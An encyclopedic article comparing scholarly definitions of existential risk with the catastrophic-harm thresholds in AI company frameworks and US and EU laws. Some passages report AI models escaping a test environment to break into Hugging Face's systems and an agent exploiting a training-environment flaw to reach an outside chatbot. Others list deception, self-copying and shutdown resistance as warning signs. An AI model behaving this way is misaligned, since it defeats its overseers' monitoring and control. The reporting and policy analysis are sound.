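# Existential Risk in AI Policy and the Calls to Govern Superintelligence

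## What "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" and "superintelligence" mean

Existential risk, a term from philosophy, means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Researchers have applied it to asteroid impacts, nuclear war and engineered viruses as well as to AI. Companies, governments and campaigners now use it when arguing over how states should control superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. In May 2023, for example, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI, cited "the possibility of existential risk" in *Governance of superintelligence* as a reason for international oversight of the most powerful AI. The similar term "global catastrophic risk" means a risk of very great worldwide harm from which humanity might recover. In laws and company rules, "catastrophic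 risk" means a risk of deaths or financial damage above a stated threshold, which varies by document.

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever did not define "existential risk", so what the phrase commits them to depends on how the reader defines it. It might mean that AI could kill everyone, that it could leave people alive in a condition they could never escape or, more loosely, that it could do enormous damage. Scholars reject the loose meaning, and they have revised the definition that covers the other two several times since 2002.

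### From extinction to lost potential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in its present sense. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by how many people they threaten and by whether the victims could recover (endurable) or not (terminal). For example, a recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

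A "terminal" outcome need not be deadly. Bostrom counted a lifetime prison sentence as terminal because the prisoner goes on living but loses the life he hoped for. Humanity could also survive an existential catastrophe. A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, would count as endurable rather than existential because humanity could eventually recover.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) added two adjectives to the definition. Extinction had to be "premature", and the lost potential had to be for "desirable" development. Under the first condition, a civilisation that realises a good part of its potential and dies only when the universe runs out of usable energy has not suffered an existential catastrophe. The second makes the definition partly a value judgement. A rich civilisation of machines without consciousness would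 count as a catastrophe, because nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. Permanent stagnation, in which people survive but never regain, or never reach, a high level of technology, would also count.

Bostrom also changed his position on when human extinction counts as an existential catastrophe. In 2002 he assumed that existing is no worse than not existing, and conceded that if this were false, human extinction would not count. In 2013 he counted every premature extinction, including any that some theories of value would regard as fairly benign. Under the later definition, showing that an existential catastrophe is bad requires a further argument.

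In *The Precipice*, a book for general readers, Ord (2020) shortened the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This covers extinction, since an extinct species has no potential left. Ord distinguishes three kinds of existential catastrophe by the future that becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world with civilisation intact but in a terrible form. He excludes new dark ages that eventually end but includes cases where a remote chance of recovery remains, and he deliberately sets no exact threshold.

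The definition can cover outcomes in which nobody dies or even suffers. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis quotes Ord's example of an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, which would be an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential far exceeds its present state. Advocates and opponents of a permanent worldwide halt to technological progress could therefore both appeal to existential risk. The definition also covers losses that build up slowly, without a single disaster.

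Writers often confuse the catastrophe, which is an event or process, with the risk, which is the chance of it happening. Convergence Analysis gives the example of a biosecurity paper whose model assigned certain pandemics a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". This could mean that one such pandemic in ten thousand would wipe out humanity, or that one in ten thousand would carry some danger of doing so. OpenAI's phrase "possibility of existential risk" has the same ambiguity, since read literally it means a chance that there is a chance of catastrophe.

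Bostrom's account of probability suggests a charitable reading of OpenAI's phrase. For Bostrom, a cave is unsafe if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, even if the cave is empty. He treats the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because some people at the time feared that it would ignite the atmosphere, and only later did everyone know that this was physically impossible. If a risk exists wherever the evidence cannot exclude the bad outcome, then anyone who accepts that the outcome is possible has already accepted that there is a risk. Read this way, OpenAI's phrase conveys a good deal about how bad the catastrophe would be but very little about how likely it is.

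### Putting numbers on the loss

"Potential" is hard to measure, and in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) describe a case that Bostrom's wording does not settle. A totalitarian regime takes over the earth, and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons to avoid it as to avoid a permanent tyranny. But if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability.

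The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves developed this approach. Her *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) first explains why extinction alone makes a poor definition. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does. *Homo sapiens* might also evolve into another species, or be replaced by one with equally rich lives, and neither change need be a loss. Some outcomes that leave people alive seem about as bad as extinction, such as a nuclear war after which the survivors never get beyond subsistence farming, or climate damage that permanently and greatly reduces the number of people the earth can support.

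She keeps extinction as the yardstick, however. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(before C) − E(given C) > α × [E(before C) − E(given immediate, painless extinction)]

where E is the expected value of the future and α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% and says that 50% would also be reasonable.

Suppose that the expected value of the future was 100 before the tyranny with a 1% chance of escape took over, and that immediate extinction has a value of 0. Suppose also that escape would restore all 100, and that life under the regime is worth no more than extinction. The takeover then reduces expected value to 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1, a loss of 99 units, which passes either cut-off. If the regime later removes the last hope of escape, expected value falls from 1 to 0, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count as a second existential catastrophe. If the rebels win instead,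 expected value rises from 1 back to 100. They call this kind of improvement an "existential eucatastrophe".

If the regime were milder, so that life under it was worth 20, the sum would be 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8, a loss of 79.2. That loss counts as existential if α is 50%, but not if α is 90%. Two people who agree on every fact about this tyranny could therefore disagree about whether it is existential only because they chose different values of α.

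Greaves uses the escape case to argue against defining "potential" as the best future that remains possible. Under the regime, the best future still has a one in a hundred chance of happening, so by that definition humanity has lost none of its potential. She concludes that the word is useful only when it means expected value.

Greaves also revises her formula to ask what an event would *cause*, given the evidence beforehand, and not simply what people would believe after learning of it. Suppose AI has made the regime impossible to overthrow, but only the inner circle knows, and the public finds out years later. The public's estimate of expected value then drops sharply, although the takeover, not the discovery, did the damage. She adds the word "permanent" to her preferred definition to exclude enormous but brief suffering after which life returns to normal.

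Any definition with a cut-off leaves out the losses below it, which can be large. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, describes a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but make all of future civilisation 5% less valuable. If a surviving free world is worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, while accepting it has a value of 95. Someone who considered only existential risk would still accept. The essay attributes this mistake to the assumption that the future will be either excellent or nearly worthless, with little in between. In a discussion of the related forum post *Against Maxipok*, one reader replied that most events that permanently set the future's course might leave less than 10% of its value, and would then count as existential catastrophes themselves.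 If so, the cut-off misses little in practice. The disagreement depends on how value is distributed across possible futures, and nobody has good evidence on that.

### Why the last one per cent might matter most

Convergence Analysis quotes Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who loosely define a global catastrophic risk as one that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. Every existential risk fits this definition, but most risks that fit it are not existential. Long before anyone used either term in this way, the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked whether the two differ in kind or only in size.

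In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the first war. In a world of eight billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second only 80 million more, so his claim is wrong if only deaths count. But Parfit also counted the future that extinction would prevent. The earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is a few thousand years old, so if the survivors of the first war rebuild, nearly all of human history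 is still to come. Bostrom calculated that a billion people living at a time for a billion years would make 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length, or more than a hundred million future lives for each of the last 80 million deaths.

The comparison assumes that the survivors rebuild. If they never could, the war that killed 99% would itself be an existential catastrophe. It also assumes that nothing else ends humanity soon afterwards. The philosopher David Thorstad, in the podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, objects that such calculations ignore this background risk. Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had studied the matter typically put total existential risk for this century at 10 to 20%. If the risk stayed at that level in every century, humanity could expect to last only another five to ten centuries. With a billion people alive at a time, that is five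 to ten billion lives, so the step from 99% to 100% would be about as large as the step from peace to 99%. For Parfit's "very much greater" to hold on these figures, risk must be high now but later fall close to zero for a very long time, which philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis.

Bostrom explicitly assumed that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it occurs or on whether the person already exists. Many philosophers reject the last assumption. In Jan Narveson's formula, morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people.

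Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, defends a version of this neutrality against Jeff McMahan, who holds that human extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes. Both discuss Jonathan Glover's case of a pill that gives everyone alive the best possible life but makes them all infertile. McMahan thinks that taking the pill would make things worse. Since nobody alive loses by it, he infers that the people who would never exist must matter for their own sakes. Roberts agrees that they matter but denies that never existing is a loss that counts. On her view, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists at some time in that outcome. Parents wrong no one by not having a third child who would have been happy, but they do wrong if they bring a child into avoidable misery, because that child exists and suffers it. She concludes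 that, other things being equal, extinction is neither better nor worse than survival.

According to Roberts, McMahan replies that the two children deserve the same treatment. If a miserable life is a reason against creating someone, a happy life should be a reason in favour. Roberts answers that this parity assumes the point in dispute, that losses count even in worlds where the person who loses never exists. Neither can refute the other without appealing to the intuition they disagree about. On Roberts's view, mass killing is still a terrible wrong because its victims exist, but the deaths of the last survivors don't involve the vast additional loss that Parfit saw in them.

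Antinatalists go further and hold that it would be better if no more people came into existence. Greaves adds people who give preventing suffering strong priority over happiness, and people who think humans harm other animals so much that an early end to humanity would be a net gain. Her standard of "nearly as bad as extinction" does not pick out a disaster for any of these people, because they don't think extinction would be a great loss. But she points out that many of them would still regard a permanent world tyranny as a catastrophe and would want a word for it.

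One can also reach Parfit's conclusion without adding up happy lives. Parfit wrote that people who care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world would agree with him. For them, extinction would be so bad because the highest achievements would lie in future centuries. This argument still depends on future people, but the value lies in what they would do.

The choice of assumption can reverse a conclusion about AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average, and he supposes they could expect 1,400 with superintelligence and the medicine it might produce. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* is below about 97%. This calculation treats a 50% chance that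 everyone dies the same as the certain death of half of humanity, so Parfit's gap disappears. In a note at the head of the online version, Bostrom warns that the analysis leaves out important factors, including the perspective that gives weight to all future generations. From that perspective, accepting a 97% chance of extinction would be close to the worst choice available.

### Five outcomes under four definitions

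The table applies the definitions to five cases. Bostrom's two versions and Ord's agree on all of them and share a column.

| Outcome | Extinction only | Lost potential (Bostrom, Ord) | Lost expected value (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, Greaves) | Global catastrophe (Bostrom and Ćirković) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack that kills 60 people | No | No | No | No |
| Pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity | No | No | No, unless it wrecks the long-term outlook | Yes |
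| Collapse of civilisation, then recovery | No | No | Depends on the odds of recovery at the time | Yes |
| Permanent worldwide tyranny | No | Yes | Yes, if life under it is bad enough | Yes |
| Premature extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the future was worth having | Yes |

The cyberattack is the only case with a "no" in all four columns, yet some legal thresholds for "catastrophic risk" are low enough to include it. The pandemic would kill some 800 million people, more than any disaster in history, but it would be existential only if it pushed the world towards a collapse from which it could not recover.

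Bostrom and Ord would not count the collapse as an existential catastrophe, because civilisation recovered, so the loss was not permanent. On an expected-value definition, the answer depends on how likely recovery was when civilisation fell. If recovery had a 95% chance, expected value dropped from 100 to about 95, which is far from any cut-off. If it had a 5% chance, expected value dropped to about 5, and the collapse was an existential catastrophe even though humanity later recovered. That result sounds strange in hindsight, but the definition suits decisions made beforehand, when nobody can know which collapses will be temporary.

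People who use "existential risk" to mean only extinction differ from everyone else in how they treat tyranny. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a regime that rules for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills the last humans. Under the extinction-only definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord find it more sensible to place the catastrophe at the regime's takeover, after which humanity was bound to die out from one cause or another. They still like the simplicity of the word "extinction", and advise writers who mean only that to say "extinction risk".

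Read strictly, then, OpenAI's phrase refers to the last two rows of the table and perhaps to some collapses. The statement's comparisons fit this reading only loosely. OpenAI named nuclear energy as a technology with the same property. Bostrom regarded all-out nuclear war as an existential risk, but not a smaller exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan. He put the chance that peaceful reactors would destroy the planet at zero.

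### Superintelligence, AGI, misalignment and loss of control

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the usual definition of the term: an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. OpenAI defined it more loosely as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI", without specifying how much more capable. That definition also depends on the meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Fortune's *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023) explains as general-purpose AI that could perform any cognitive task as well as a person. OpenAI forecast that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations, which is a less demanding standard than Bostrom's. Bostrom now declines to define either term precisely because his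 argument about timing does not depend on exactly how they are defined, but a law or treaty would need a more precise definition.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Bostrom gave an early example in 2002, in which a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Either can happen without the other. Engineers may notice a misaligned system and switch it off, and people may hand over control willingly, a possibility that *Beyond Existential Risk* lists alongside involuntary takeover.

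A catastrophe is existential only if the loss is permanent and very large, and it need not involve extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a misaligned superintelligence that takes power from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves the human species much as people conserve giant pandas.

The scholarly term is awkward to use in politics partly because human extinction may not count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on earth, and Greaves adds that it must be sentient. Greaves accepts that if AI replaced all humans and filled the future with flourishing minds of another kind, this need not be an existential catastrophe from an impartial point of view.

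## How AI companies and laws define catastrophic harm

AI companies and legislators mostly avoid these difficulties by defining catastrophic harm by the number of casualties and the amount of financial damage. California's law on frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's main safety policy sets a higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither definition mentions extinction, although OpenAI's 2023 definition mentioned existential risk.

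### How OpenAI revised its definition

OpenAI first wrote down its rules in December 2023, seven months after Altman, Brockman and Sutskever warned of existential risk. A footnote to its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined catastrophic risk as any risk of severe harm or death for "many individuals", or of hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and added that "this includes, but is not limited to, existential risk". The definition gave no number for "many" and did not explain "existential".

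OpenAI used its definition to choose which dangers to track, but based its response on what a model could do. The company graded each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It could release a model only if the grade, after safeguards, was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if the grade was high or below. A model reached "critical" autonomy if, for example, it could do AI research with no human help. OpenAI said it was worried about an "intelligence explosion", in which a system keeps getting better at improving itself and gains abilities faster than people can react. That is one way an existential catastrophe might begin. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative.

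In April 2025 OpenAI replaced "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm", which its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defined as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition now included a rough number of casualties but no longer referred to existential risk. Extinction is still covered because it would exceed that number. The change matters more for permanent tyranny, which Bostrom and Ord count as existential. A regime that ruled forever without killing or injuring many people, and kept the economy growing, could have counted in 2023 as "severe harm" to many individuals, but it is hard to fit under the 2025 wording.

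OpenAI also adopted five tests for deciding which abilities to track most closely. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible path to causing harm. That harm must be severe in the defined sense, new (nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement met all five tests. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company would deal with it through its terms of service and by watching for misuse after release.

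Each area has two levels. A model at the High level makes a known kind of harm significantly more likely, and OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards while still in development. In biology, for example, a model is High if it helps someone with basic training make a known biological weapon, and Critical if it helps an expert design a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI wrote that such a new weapon could cause millions of deaths. For self-improvement, one sign of the Critical level is a model that produces a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI feared that its oversight could not keep up and that people might lose control of the system.

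Under its own rules, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Its rules on release, however, have become looser. Before 2025, OpenAI said it would release nothing above medium risk. According to Fortune, it would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar.

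Researchers differ on how firmly these rules bind OpenAI. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) credits the leading companies with "firm pre-commitments to halt or withhold deployment" when safeguards are missing. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines what the framework lets each decision-maker do and finds that it requests some safety tests but demands none. The chief executive appoints the internal safety advisers, can reject their advice and can decide without them, though a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The two readings are compatible because OpenAI committed in writing to halt in certain cases, but the document gives no outsider the power to enforce that commitment.

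OpenAI first had to apply the commitment in August 2026, when it had evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. A month earlier, other OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, but some Astra training continued in computing environments that met new security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating.

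So the rule had some effect, at considerable cost to the company. But in the same weeks, OpenAI also wrote the security requirements that allowed work to resume. The 2025 text had left the Critical standard to be specified later, so outsiders have no fixed standard for judging whether the halt was complete enough or long enough.

The 2025 definition may not last either. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching the critical levels it had imagined. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

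OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, organises safeguards by the stage a model has reached. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the three stages as research, use by staff, and release to the public. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not think training a model to behave well is enough to prevent harm. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence of its safety falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold release without having to estimate how many people the model might kill.

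### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, used almost the same scale of harm as OpenAI's framework. It described catastrophic risk as "large-scale devastation", such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that was directly caused by an AI model and would not have happened without it. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model that crossed a threshold of ability needed the security and safeguards of the next level, and Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not provide them. The company dropped that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones might take the lead.

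Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version appeared in September 2025, uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". It does not set a threshold number of deaths. DeepMind runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one of these levels. When a model reaches a level, the framework calls for tighter security around it and a review of the safety case before public release.

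*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper DeepMind researchers published in April 2025, is more explicit about extinction. It addresses harms "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". It gives existential risks that permanently destroy humanity as clear examples of severe harm, and leaves it to society to decide which lesser harms also count. It is the only DeepMind text that discusses existential risk directly, but it is a research plan and sets no rules for any particular model.

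### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

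- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Under California's law, how the harm happens matters as much as its size. A cyberattack that kills 60 people is not a global catastrophe under the scholarly definitions, but it counts under the law if an AI system carried it out by itself. If a criminal gang closely directed the system throughout, the same attack would probably fall outside the cyberattack clause, because people were supervising the system. The law also excludes harm from information that was already public in similar form and harm from lawful activity by the federal government.

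The law requires developers above a set size to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law does not prohibit building or releasing a dangerous model. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

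SB 53 changes the position that Coggins and colleagues described, since a company that breaks its own published framework now also breaks the law. OpenAI responded in May 2026 by publishing a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it named as the framework that California requires. It covers risks that a model will contribute to "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages" in one incident. This paraphrase is narrower than the statute in one respect, because California also counts serious injuries. An accident with five deaths and 60 serious injuries would exceed the legal threshold but not OpenAI's figure, though OpenAI's broader phrase "severe harm" might still cover it.

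OpenAI therefore has two definitions in force, in documents that require different actions from the company. The governance framework has the lower threshold and the milder consequence. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added further safeguards. The instruction to halt development at the Critical level, which is the rule that matters most for an existential catastrophe, is in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) still described that framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but the company did not designate it under the California law.

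The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The amended version adopts California's concept of catastrophic risk, with its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, and drops the ban on release. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

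### The European Union and the 2022 American law

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which it defines without a minimum number of deaths. A systemic risk comes from the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because of harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The harm must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the products that other firms build on the model. This definition is wider than California's and could cover damage to elections or civil liberties even if nobody is injured. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if the amount of computation used to train it exceeds a set threshold.

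Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how. The code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way to show compliance. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must act on it, which may mean restricting or withdrawing the model.

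The Code comes closer than the American state laws to what scholars mean by "existential", although its definition of loss of control does not mention extinction. It lists harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse among the features that make a risk systemic. California's definition depends on the size of the harm and how it came about, not on whether people could recover from it.

One American statute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Congress passed it in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. The act separately defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Its definition of existential risk is simpler than Bostrom's or Ord's and leaves out permanent tyranny, which would count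 as a global catastrophe instead.

This federal law mentions human extinction, but it is a planning law and places no duties on AI developers. It required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess such threats over the next 30 years and to prepare a strategy for keeping the population alive through a catastrophe. The threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies. Some states have laws that regulate AI companies, but those laws do not mention extinction.

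The table compares the definitions. The last column refers only to the definition itself.

| Document | Term | Deaths or injuries | Money | Extinction or existential risk named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Catastrophic risk | "Many" people | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
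| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Systemic risk | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | No |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | No |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | Severe harm | No number | No sum | No |
| Google DeepMind, AGI safety paper, 2025 | Severe harm | No number | No sum | Yes |
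| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | No |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | No |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Systemic risk | No number | No sum | No |
| United States, 2022 Act | Existential risk | Human extinction | No sum | Yes |

### Why the numbers are so low

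About 8.2 billion people are alive, which is 164 million times California's threshold of 50 deaths. At 50 deaths a day and with no births, it would take about 450,000 years for everyone to die, longer than the roughly 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. OpenAI's threshold of "thousands" of deaths is higher, but it is still closer to California's than to extinction. If "thousands" starts at 2,000, OpenAI's threshold is 40 times California's, and extinction would involve about four million times as many deaths as OpenAI's threshold.

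These thresholds are minimums, so the laws cover extinction too. But California's law does not distinguish between an AI-designed virus that kills everyone and an accident that kills 51 people, the fewest deaths that meet its threshold. Both count as catastrophic risks, and a company that neglects either faces the same maximum penalty. Parfit, by contrast, thought that the largest difference lay between the deaths of 99% of people and the deaths of all.

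Drafters have practical reasons to count this way. A court can count deaths and add up the cost of damage, but it would struggle to decide whether an event had destroyed a large fraction of humanity's potential. Scholars have not agreed on a cut-off either. In California, the vetoed SB 1047 referred to "mass casualties", which SB 53 replaced with a number.

Harm is also easier to attribute when it results from a single incident. Investigators can ask what the model did, who was supervising it and whether the deaths would have occurred anyway. They could hardly do the same for a decline in human influence spread over 20 years and a dozen companies.

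An insurer can cover a $1 billion accident from many clients' premiums, and the prospect of higher premiums gives a company some reason to be careful. Liability and insurance would not work for extinction, which would leave no claimants or insurers. Even a disaster well short of extinction could cost more than any AI company owns, and beyond that point the company has no more to lose from a larger disaster. Rules against the largest harms therefore have to apply before the harm occurs, and such rules are easier to justify if the legal trigger is an event people can imagine happening next year.

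Mengesha gives another reason to state a number, based on experiments on climate cooperation. Players in these games must together contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. When they do not know where the threshold for disaster lies, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate and understand what is at stake, because each expects the others to hold back. A legal threshold can remove only part of this uncertainty. Companies would know when their duties begin, but nobody knows how capable or how badly controlled an AI system would have to be before a catastrophe became irreversible.

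### What rules for single incidents can miss

A law that covers only large single incidents can miss harm that builds up. A thousand separate accidents with 40 deaths each would kill 40,000 people without any of them reaching the threshold in California's SB 53. The law also might not cover people gradually handing over so many decisions to AI systems that they could no longer take them back. And because SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity, the federal government could use AI to establish a permanent tyranny, changing laws to keep its actions legal, without creating a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

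Company rules have a similar weakness. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI's framework deals only with specific, named dangers that the company can measure. The framework's fifth test allows for slow disasters, since a harm qualifies if no feasible remedy exists. But the harm must also be measurable, and a gradual loss of human influence is hard to measure. Mengesha points to cases that fall between the categories, such as a model that escapes its developer but fails to improve itself. If nobody has died, no rule clearly sets out what should happen next.

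Defenders of the low thresholds can reply that small and large disasters often begin in the same way. A model that hides its abilities from testers, copies itself to an outside computer or resists being shut down is a warning of both. The July break-in at Hugging Face killed no one, yet it led OpenAI to change how it trains its most capable models. SB 53 also requires companies to report some incidents in which nobody has been hurt. One example is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

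On 20 September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, an OpenAI agent used a flaw in its training environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It now has a central control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A faster shutdown is useful whether an escape could kill 60 people or threaten everyone.

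The reply is weaker if the first serious failure leaves no chance to learn from it. Much of what is known about nuclear safety and public health came from accidents and outbreaks. Mengesha doubts that AI governance can develop this way, because the possible harm is growing while the time to respond is shrinking. He proposes a public registry in which companies and governments would record in advance what they would do in specified emergencies. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. The registry would make warnings harder to ignore, but it would not help if a disaster came without warning.

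Some existential catastrophes might not produce the warning signs that companies look for, such as deception and escape. Those signs show that a model is disobeying people. A ruler who used AI to secure permanent power would want a model that obeyed perfectly, and such a model could pass every test for loss of control.

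## How presidents, diplomats and UN officials use the word "existential"

Political leaders have warned of "existential" threats from AI since 2023. Some mean human extinction, while others mean losing control of AI systems, the use of AI in war, damage to democracy, or simply a very serious problem. In joint statements about AI, governments use milder words, such as "catastrophic", "severe" or "serious". Many leaders also give stern speeches about AI without using the word "existential".

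### From the Statement on AI Risk to the Paris summit

Much of the political talk of extinction goes back to the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It asks the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, as it does with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, and does not use the word "existential". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement did not specify a cause, probability or remedy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it.

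Politicians soon repeated the warning, usually as the opinion of experts. In June 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters that scientists had declared AI an "existential threat" on a par with nuclear war. The warning, published two weeks earlier, had used the phrase "risk of extinction". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the warning in her State of the Union speech that September. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted it in October but told his audience they did not need to lose sleep over it.

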